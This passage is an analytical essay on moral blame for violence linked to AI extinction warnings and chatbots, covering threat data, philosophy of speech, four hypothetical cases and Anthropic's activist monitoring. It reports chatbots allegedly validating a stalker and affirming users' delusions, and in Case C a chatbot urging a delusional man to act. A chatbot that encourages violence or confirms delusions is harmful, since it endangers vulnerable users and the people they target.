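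Roughly one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so any service with 800 million users will have a great many who are psychotic for reasons unrelated to it. The 560,000 figure is therefore not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. McHugh's list of two murders and a mass shooting linked to chatbots doesn't give a rate either, because it includes only the cases that reporters or lawyers noticed and leaves out any attacks that a calming conversation prevented.

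To estimate a rate ratio, researchers would have to compare delusional people who talk to a chatbot with similar people who don't. Comparing heavy users with everyone else would fail, because someone who is becoming ill may stop sleeping and talk to a chatbot all night. The illness would then explain both the chatting and the violence. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), a review of how AI might radicalise people, combines existing theories of radicalisation into a framework. This framework could help researchers choose what to measure, but they would still need to compare similar people who do and don't talk to a chatbot.

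AI developers could estimate changes in risk better than outsiders. A company could give a new memory feature to a random half of its users first, then check whether conversations about violence, a warning sign, become more common in that half than in the other. Attacks themselves would still be too rare to compare.

### Threats against the AI industry

Evidence about AI-risk rhetoric itself is much thinner. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), a November analysis by Jordyn Abrams for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), argues from selected examples that anti-technology content on social media may lead to violence. Examples can show that this is possible, but not how many people see the same content without becoming violent.

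Threat counts come mainly from the Soufan Center, a security research group. In a November brief, before the attack on Altman's home, it warned about online threats to sabotage data centres (The Soufan Center (2025)). Its *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) covers posts about data centres, mostly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. The group found hundreds of posts with threatening language, a small fraction of the total. Most direct threats of violence targeted infrastructure rather than people, and many of the other threatening posts looked rhetorical, such as a picture of a guillotine under a construction announcement.

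Those posts are a poor measure of the effect of extinction warnings. The search covered posts about data centres, not AI in general, and the main complaints were about electricity and water. The number of posts began to rise in April 2026, the month of the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco, so some of the later anger may be a reaction to violence and the news about it.

After the attack on Altman's home, The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found a "limited but notable volume" of messages supporting the attacker, far fewer than Luigi Mangione received.

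Executives have faced more direct threats. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on April 15 with an envelope bearing an executive's name. He told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed." The incident ended without violence or an arrest. In another case, a man who had applied for a job at the company under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children over a supposed theft. That sounds like a personal grievance, but a simple tally of threats against AI companies would include it alongside threats from people who fear human extinction from AI.

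Hostility to technology is also much older than the current warnings about AI. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, dates anti-technology violence back decades, if not centuries, and describes a quiet rise in anti-technology extremism over the past fifteen years. ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on April 3, 2026, a week before the attack on Altman's home, for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. The arrested man had more than 200,000 Instagram followers. Kaczynski was attacking industrial society before most people had heard the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, so a comparison of violence before and after the warnings would have to allow for a trend already under way.

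Some researchers blame causes other than talk of extinction. Veilleux-Lepage's *Beyond Misuse* (2026) argues that AI is creating grievances by disrupting jobs and institutions, regardless of what anyone says about extinction. Combs's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) reports the view that companies cause desperation when they describe AI as both disruptive and inevitable. This is expert opinion, not measurement. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* notes that the journal that published Veilleux-Lepage's framework calls it theoretical, and that the framework does not try to predict how often violence will occur.

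### Why nobody can calculate a rate ratio for AI warnings

Calculating a rate ratio requires four numbers: how many people heard the warnings, how many of them attacked someone, how many similar people did not hear the warnings, and how many of those attacked someone. For AI-risk rhetoric, the public record contains one alleged attacker whose exposure is well established, Moreno-Gama, but it does not contain the other three numbers.

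The fact that one attacker had heard the extinction argument is very weak evidence that the argument raised the risk of violence. If a quarter of adults had heard it and it had no effect on violence, there would still be a 25% chance that any given attacker had heard it. The chance would be much higher for someone who chooses to attack an AI company, because people read about the things that make them angry.

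Researchers should also count all serious violence, because a narrower outcome can determine the result in advance. If they count only attacks by people who fear extinction from AI, the rate among people who have never heard of that danger is zero by definition, and the risk ratio is infinite. Without the extinction argument, Moreno-Gama might have attacked nobody. But he was interested in Mangione's case, so he might instead have attacked an executive in another industry, and the argument would then have changed the victim but not the number of attacks.

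The baseline is uncertain too. *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) covers about 73 incidents. Of these, 35 had a clear link to an extremist ideology or to online subcultures that celebrate violence for its own sake, while around half had unclear motives. Even white supremacy, a long-established source of American terrorism, accounted for only three. When categories are that small, reclassifying two or three attackers could double an estimate.

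The evidence therefore falls well short of showing either that AI warnings cause violence or that they don't. It is compatible with rate ratios of both 1 and 5.

### Cases A to D

Speech that adds more attacks can still have a smaller share of the blame for any one attack by its audience, as Cases A and B show. Suppose ten million people read the essay in Case A and its rate ratio is 1.1. At a baseline of one attack a year per ten million people, the essay adds a tenth of an attack a year but accounts for only 9% of its readers' attacks. Suppose 2,000 people see the forum post in Case B and its rate ratio is 10. The post adds about one attack every 550 years, but if one of those readers does attack someone, the formula puts the post's share of the blame at 90%.

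These ratios are guesses. The writer's condemnation of private violence might push the true figure for Case A below 1, and a forum that attracts violent people would have a higher baseline risk of violence than the general public. The example still shows why a famous writer may have good reason to word an essay carefully, even when nobody could fairly blame the essay for a particular attack.

Population statistics matter much less in Case C, because the log contains direct evidence about one man. If he was only frightened until the chatbot told him to act, and he then attacked within hours, the reply was very probably a cause, whatever effect chatbots have on users on average.

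For Case D, the right comparison is with a user who looks up the same facts elsewhere. The answers are unlikely to make more people want to attack, but they could make an attack more likely to succeed if the facts were hard to find.

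## Judging moral blame for lawful warnings

The writer in Case A breaks no law in any country discussed so far, and the forum user in Case B probably breaks none in the United States. They may still have behaved badly. American law protects a lot of harmful speech because judges do not trust officials to decide which speech to punish. That reason doesn't apply to an ordinary reader who thinks less of someone for what they wrote. Blame also harms a person less than prison or damages do, so it needs less proof. But speakers can be blamed only for something they did, and philosophers disagree about how far one adult can be to blame for what another freely chooses to do.

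### Whether the attacker's choice clears the speaker

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that the press should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker may deserve punishment for giving the same opinion to "an excited mob" outside a corn dealer's house. Unlike a mob, a newspaper reader has time to think and to hear an answer. The same distinction separates publishing an essay that accuses AI companies of risking everyone's lives from reading it through a megaphone to an angry crowd outside an executive's home. Online forums are harder to classify, because someone reading alone has time to think but may still get angrier with every post.

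T. M. Scanlon built a general principle on Mill's idea in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that a government may not justify restricting speech by citing harms that happen only because the speech persuaded people that a harmful act was worth doing. A person who acts on an argument has weighed it for himself, so the speaker's contribution is "superseded by the agent's own judgment". But someone who gives a thief the combination to a safe has contributed something that the thief's judgment does not replace.

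Scanlon's principle limits governments, so a writer cannot cite it as proof that they did nothing wrong. Scanlon later decided it was too strict even as a limit on law.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré reached a similar view in *Causation in the Law* (1959) by looking at how people ordinarily talk about causes. In one example, a man drops a lit cigarette in some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that only the second man caused the forest fire, because a free, deliberate and informed act breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. Someone who persuaded another person to do wrong could still be responsible, since they treated inducement as a separate ground of responsibility.

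The political philosopher Jeffrey Howard argues in *Dangerous Speech* (2019) that the ordinary duty not to endanger other people includes a duty not to say things that make listeners more likely to do them serious wrong. On his view, a listener's choice to act does not clear the speaker. Suppose a woman leaves a loaded gun with a man who has threatened his neighbour. The decision to fire it is his, but she has still wronged the neighbour. Howard thinks words can endanger someone in much the same way. He treats whether the state should enforce the duty as a separate question.

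Howard writes mainly about speakers who advocate serious wrongs, such as terrorist recruiters. His argument is harder to apply to someone who gives a warning without advocating anything wrong. A public health official who announces an outbreak may know that somebody could blame foreigners for it and attack them, but keeping quiet would endanger far more people.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds people accountable for what they do together if each intentionally takes part. He applies this to the thousands of airmen who took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, though almost any of them could truthfully have said that the city would have burned without him. By the same reasoning, forum users who cheer on someone's plan to kill cannot excuse themselves by saying that one more post made no difference. But someone who only shares an attacker's fear has not taken part in the attack.

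Howard is right that an attacker's free choice does not cancel the speaker's duties. Tom chose freely in both versions of Ana's story, but she was to blame only in the second. Scanlon, Hart and Honoré explain why the attacker normally deserves most of the blame. A speaker's share of the blame grows if the speaker recommended the violence, knew it was likely or joined in.

### The dispute after the attack on Altman's home

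Two days after the firebombing, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser and technology investor, wrote on X that "doomers" should take "a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further and said that people who preach an apocalypse cult are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, according to a paraphrase in The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026).

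Neither accusation specifies who did what. "Doomers" includes academics, campaigners and some of the people who run AI companies. "Followers" suggests that somebody was leading Moreno-Gama, but no public evidence shows that anyone directed him. The legal part of Andreessen's claim also fails the tests for incitement and complicity.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI alarm, makes a more careful argument. She told Goldman that PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, is "never advocating violence", but that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people without any call to attack. If prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, she said, nobody should be surprised when someone is "driven to extreme action". The evidence that such rhetoric causes violence is thin, but her claim that violence is foreseeable is reasonable.

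According to The AI Daily Brief's paraphrase, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the condemnations of violence by the movement's leaders feel more like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice" than a real wish to prevent violence. He also complained that people in the movement call people like him murderers and traitors.

PauseAI's statement called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". Elmore said her organisation was being "smeared" by the connection to the attack. Yudkowsky also rejected private violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that it is "easy to conflate" groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

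In Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*, Lubrano says the term "lone wolves" is inaccurate because such attackers are "embedded in some sort of digital ecosystem". An online community can influence an attacker even if no group in it did anything wrong. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was inappropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and said preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

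People's actions before the attack help test Ball's suspicion, because they had less to gain then by looking peaceful. A PauseAI moderator had warned Moreno-Gama, and Stop AI had told him he would be banned for speaking about violence. When Stop AI's co-founder, Sam Kirchner, disappeared, people who knew him alerted the AI companies' security teams. These actions are inconsistent with a token disclaimer, but they don't answer Ball's complaint about people who call their opponents murderers.

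### Whether belief in extinction licenses violence

Jordan Schachtel makes a more ambitious accusation in Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*. He accepts that the movement's condemnations seem sincere, but says they are inconsistent with its beliefs, which put "no logical ceiling on justified action". If AI really threatens everyone, he asks, what moral framework allows people to stop at writing articles? His argument needs four premises:

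1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops its development.
2. The larger a harm is, the more extreme the action that anyone may take to prevent it.
3. Violence against AI companies would make extinction less likely.
4. Lawful action would fail.

People who warn about extinction have accepted only the first premise. Schachtel gets the second from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, which he says most of these people openly embrace. He never argues for the third, and he raises the fourth as a question, asking what they will do if democracy proves too slow.

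His arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. With eight billion people alive, an act that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives on average. A strict utilitarian might then think that killing one executive to do so was justified. But an attack that *raises* the chance by the same amount leads to eight deaths on average, plus the victim's. The huge stakes magnify harm as much as benefit, so the utilitarian's answer depends on whether the attack lowers or raises the chance of extinction.

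Most people in the movement who have spoken about violence think it hurts their cause. Yudkowsky argued that other people and other data centres would carry on after an attack. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, said terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent, according to The AI Daily Brief. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued that killing for a cause would "make leaders feel like cowards caving to terrorists" if they then supported it. The movement wants an international treaty and needs politicians to support it in public, so making them reluctant to do so would cause serious harm.

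However, a pseudonymous critic on X replied that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. This objection is fair, since someone who rejects murder only because it would not work has no reason to reject it when it might. Moreno-Gama's own words suggest another weakness. In January he objected to killing Altman on the grounds that one person would not make much of a dent, but that reasoning does not rule out a campaign of many killings.

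A better reply rejects the second premise. Most moral views hold that people have a right not to be killed, even if killing them would produce a better result, and many utilitarians support firm rules against private violence because people so often err when they decide that their own case is an exception. Uncertainty strengthens this reply. The stakes are still large, since even a 10% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 800 million lives, but sincere people disagree about the forecast. Another man might sincerely believe that AI will cure cancer, which kills about ten million people a year, and that campaigners are delaying the cure. If a sincere forecast justified killing, he would be justified in killing the campaigners.

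A state enforcing a ban differs from either man because it is predictable, as Yudkowsky argued, and because it can answer to courts and voters if it gets the facts wrong. An attacker at a gate at 3:37 a.m. makes the rule, judges who broke it and enforces it, all on his own. This reply is weaker for an airstrike on a country that never agreed to the ban, whose people have no vote in the matter. But it still shows that someone can support drastic state action and oppose private attacks without contradiction.

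Critics have long put the same challenge to opponents of abortion, many of whom believe that it kills hundreds of thousands of children a year in the United States. Nearly all of them reject killing doctors, and few people think this proves they are insincere. But in 1994 Paul Hill murdered a doctor and his escort outside a Florida clinic, and defended the killings as protecting the unborn. Belief in a mass killing does not logically lead to murder, but a few people will predictably think that it does. Writers who predict extinction therefore have good reason to answer the argument for violence before a frightened reader arrives at it alone.

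Schachtel should consider that reader too. In his essay, he tells people who already believe the forecast of extinction that acting consistently with their belief leads towards violence. He means this as a criticism of them, but a young man who trusts the forecast more than he trusts Schachtel could take it as advice.

### Criteria for responsible warnings

The philosophical accounts suggest what to examine. Scanlon's defence of speakers works only if listeners can judge for themselves, which lies and hidden evidence prevent. Mill's mob shows why the audience matters. Howard's duty is owed to the people whom the speech puts in danger, who could fairly ask the speaker not to single them out for attack and to direct angry listeners elsewhere. On Kutz's account, someone who learns of a plan and keeps encouraging the planner has joined in. An assessor can therefore ask five questions about any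 warning:

- Truth and evidence: does the speaker believe the claim, and have good grounds for the confidence expressed?
- Foreseeability: what did the speaker know, at the time, about who was listening and how they might react?
- Targets: does the warning present particular people as enemies who deserve harm?
- Lawful outlets: does it give a frightened listener something lawful and worthwhile to do?
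- Conduct after a warning sign: what did the speaker do when a listener began to talk of violence?

A warning should be judged first on its accuracy rather than its tone. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, asks AI leaders to be transparent about risks while avoiding "doomerism", so that the public discussion rests on "facts and not fear". That is sound advice for someone who exaggerates, but it is less help to someone who has studied the evidence carefully and concluded that the danger is terrible, because an accurate account of a terrible danger is frightening however soberly it is written. Such writers should state how confident they really are and what would change their minds. According to The AI Daily Brief, Ball thinks certainty is what makes extinction arguments likely to stir up violence. He may be right, and writers who are not certain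 can easily say so.

#### The same questions for AI executives

AI executives have issued many of the same warnings. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Platformer also quotes Elon Musk's remark in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon" and a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that humanity "needs to wake up". After the attack, Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Casey Newton, Platformer's editor, found this hollow from someone who had spent a decade sounding the alarm, and wrote that the public's disdain for AI was "co-created by the people building the systems". (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.)

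AI executives tend to have good evidence for their warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the big labs work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so their warnings are often about progress that nobody outside can observe. Critics still see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing, because the same companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI faster. Hypocrisy is a reason to criticise an executive's conduct, but it does not make the warning false. Amodei denies that warnings by AI leaders are the main cause of public hostility, which he calls "a crisis of trust".

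They do worse at leaving frightened people lawful ways to act. Altman called for working within the democratic process, but Platformer reports that OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill, tried to weaken the European Union's AI law and backed an Illinois bill that would limit its own liability. Lobbying is lawful, and a company may honestly think a bill is bad. But a person who says a technology could end humanity, then opposes most attempts to control it, gives frightened people less reason to hope that politics will help.

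The same problem affects talk of inevitability, which the experts in Combs's article blame for desperation. An executive who says nothing can stop AI and a campaigner who says no government will ever act both tell listeners that voting and protesting are useless. One may say it cheerfully, but that makes little difference to a listener who believes he and his family are about to die.

Naming people requires more care from everyone. A campaigner may fairly say that Altman runs a company whose product he once called a threat to humanity. It is harder to justify calling him a murderer, or accusing a whole class of people of having "helped incite" an attack, as Krishnan did. Members of that class also have employers, families and home addresses, so the accusation could expose them to harassment.

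### Blame in the four cases

The writer in Case A does well on most of these questions, because they direct readers to governments, condemn private violence and, in the case as described, name no individual as an enemy. Since April 2026, any prominent writer on extinction has known that a reader might attack someone. That justifies some easy precautions, such as explaining why private violence would be wrong and not only why it would fail. A writer who has good grounds for the forecast and takes these precautions is not to blame if a reader attacks anyway. A writer who inflated the probability to sell books deserves blame for dishonesty, and some further blame if the attacker relied on the inflated claim.

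Case A leaves open how the writer responds to a worrying reader. Suppose someone emails, "I've read your book and I know what I have to do." A writer who just replies "Thank you!" has been careless. Asking what the reader means, and contacting the police if the answer is alarming, takes a few minutes. Moderators of public forums have the same duty, although they see many more messages. In hindsight, it would have been better if someone at Stop AI had asked Moreno-Gama why he wanted to know the rule on speaking about violence. But the volunteers are hard to blame, since a nervous newcomer checking the rules could as easily have asked the same question.

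The forum user in Case B is to blame for the post whether or not anyone attacks. The user approves of killing an identifiable group of people and offers no argument or lawful alternative. Posting anonymously makes the user more blameworthy, because readers who object cannot hold the user to account.

An attack would add little to that blame. If two users post the same sentence on the same night and a future attacker happens to read only one of the posts, the users have behaved equally badly and differ only in luck. The user whose post the attacker read has more to regret and may owe the victim's family an apology.

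In Case C, the user's choice does little to reduce anyone else's blame. Scanlon's argument assumes a listener who can weigh what he hears, and Hart and Honoré's requires an informed act. A delusional man who has just been told that a relative is plotting to kill him meets neither condition, and he may deserve little blame himself. Blaming the chatbot would achieve nothing unless it can understand and answer for what it did, which nobody has established. The remaining candidates for blame are the people who built and ran the chatbot.

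How much blame the company's staff deserve depends mostly on what they knew. If testing had shown that the model confirmed users' delusions, and managers released it anyway to meet a deadline, the managers are seriously to blame. On Kutz's view, an engineer who knowingly helped to release it shares the blame even if the company would have managed without him, though he deserves less than the person who made the decision. If the company had tested carefully and the failure was new, its staff may have done nothing wrong before the attack. They would still have to fix the fault and help the people it endangered.

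A California stalking case involves that last duty. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* quotes a court filing alleging that ChatGPT told a woman's stalker he was "a rational, justified actor". He has since been released, and she wants his transcripts so that she can protect herself. Her lawyer says OpenAI could help reveal his plans if it cooperated. These are one side's claims, and the stalker's privacy matters too. But if the company can see that he is planning to hurt her, it has a strong moral reason to tell someone, whatever a court decides about the transcripts.

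In Case D, the attacker alone is to blame. Nobody at the developer gave him a reason to attack or had any sign of what he wanted. That would change if his questions had revealed a plan and someone at the company had seen them. OpenAI was closer to that position before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Mother Jones (2026) reports that its leaders decided against alerting police to the future attacker's account. An honest mistake about a hard case deserves much less blame than a policy designed to avoid calling the police, and the public record does not yet show which of these explains OpenAI's decision.

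### The cost of blaming too widely

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives", as Axios reports. The company's head of alignment science, who stayed, agreed that AI could kill humanity. Under a standard that blames anyone whose alarming words precede an attack, both took a serious risk of blame by speaking. A cautious colleague with the same worries would keep quiet, and the public would lose warnings from the people best placed to give them. If the danger is real, that loss could be far worse than any attack by a frightened reader.

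According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues that activism by non-experts now adds little, because experts are already discussing the risks, and does great harm through violent outbreaks. But experts cannot pass laws, and politicians respond to voters as well as to researchers. Peaceful groups may also prevent some violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". No one has measured how many people such groups divert from violence, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to close them.

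#### Anthropic's monitoring of activists

Suspicion of critics can also spread from public argument to corporate security teams. On September 9, 2026, the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and taking a "pre-crime" approach. His evidence was a job advertisement, a 2025 podcast interview with two Anthropic security managers, and earlier press reports. Common Dreams repeated the charge as established fact in the headline *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026).

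Anthropic's own job advertisements support part of this claim. One, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, lists "activism" among the global threats to "identify, assess, and track", alongside terrorism, crime and insider risk. Boguslaw quotes another, for a more junior specialist whose duties also include investigating such threats. In a third, Anthropic sought someone to monitor social media and the dark web for threats. The senior advertisement gives the team's purpose as protecting the company's people, facilities and operations.

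In the podcast, a manager said a contractor had warned the company about an hour ahead that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. The company then took a visiting executive into a hotel by a service entrance. Most large companies would avoid driving an executive through a protest. Another manager said the aim was "proactive and predictive and preventative" threat management. The term "pre-crime" is Boguslaw's, not the managers'.

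Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) has an alarming headline, but the article is careful. It notes that the interview does not show that Anthropic can predict who will commit crimes, or that it investigated any of the protesters or reported them to police. There is also no evidence that the company used its chatbot, Claude, to watch them. Boguslaw says Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment. Ulaş (2026) reports in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* that the company rejects the allegations.

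The closest thing to a direct answer is a statement Anthropic gave The Wall Street Journal in July, two months before Boguslaw's article: "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The company said the process let it catch escalation early. The Journal added that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police. That suggests the process finds some of the right people, but it doesn't show how many harmless people Anthropic also tracks.

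Some monitoring is clearly justified after incidents like the one in Anthropic's lobby that Ellis and colleagues describe. In another case, a man told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". Anthropic reported him to San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its policy. He later told The San Francisco Standard that he was "just fucking around". Boguslaw treats the report as policing without due process. But reporting him seems to have been the right choice, since he had named a target and said he had a rifle, especially after Tumbler Ridge. Withholding the messages is harder to defend, because police cannot judge whether a threat is a joke without reading it.

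The statement to the Journal is about behaviour, while the advertisements list activism, which is mostly lawful expression of opinion. A person who buys a rifle and names a victim belongs on a security team's list, but someone who organises a march doesn't, even if it blocks an executive's route to a hotel. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing what puts a person on its list, who can see the information, and how long the company keeps it.
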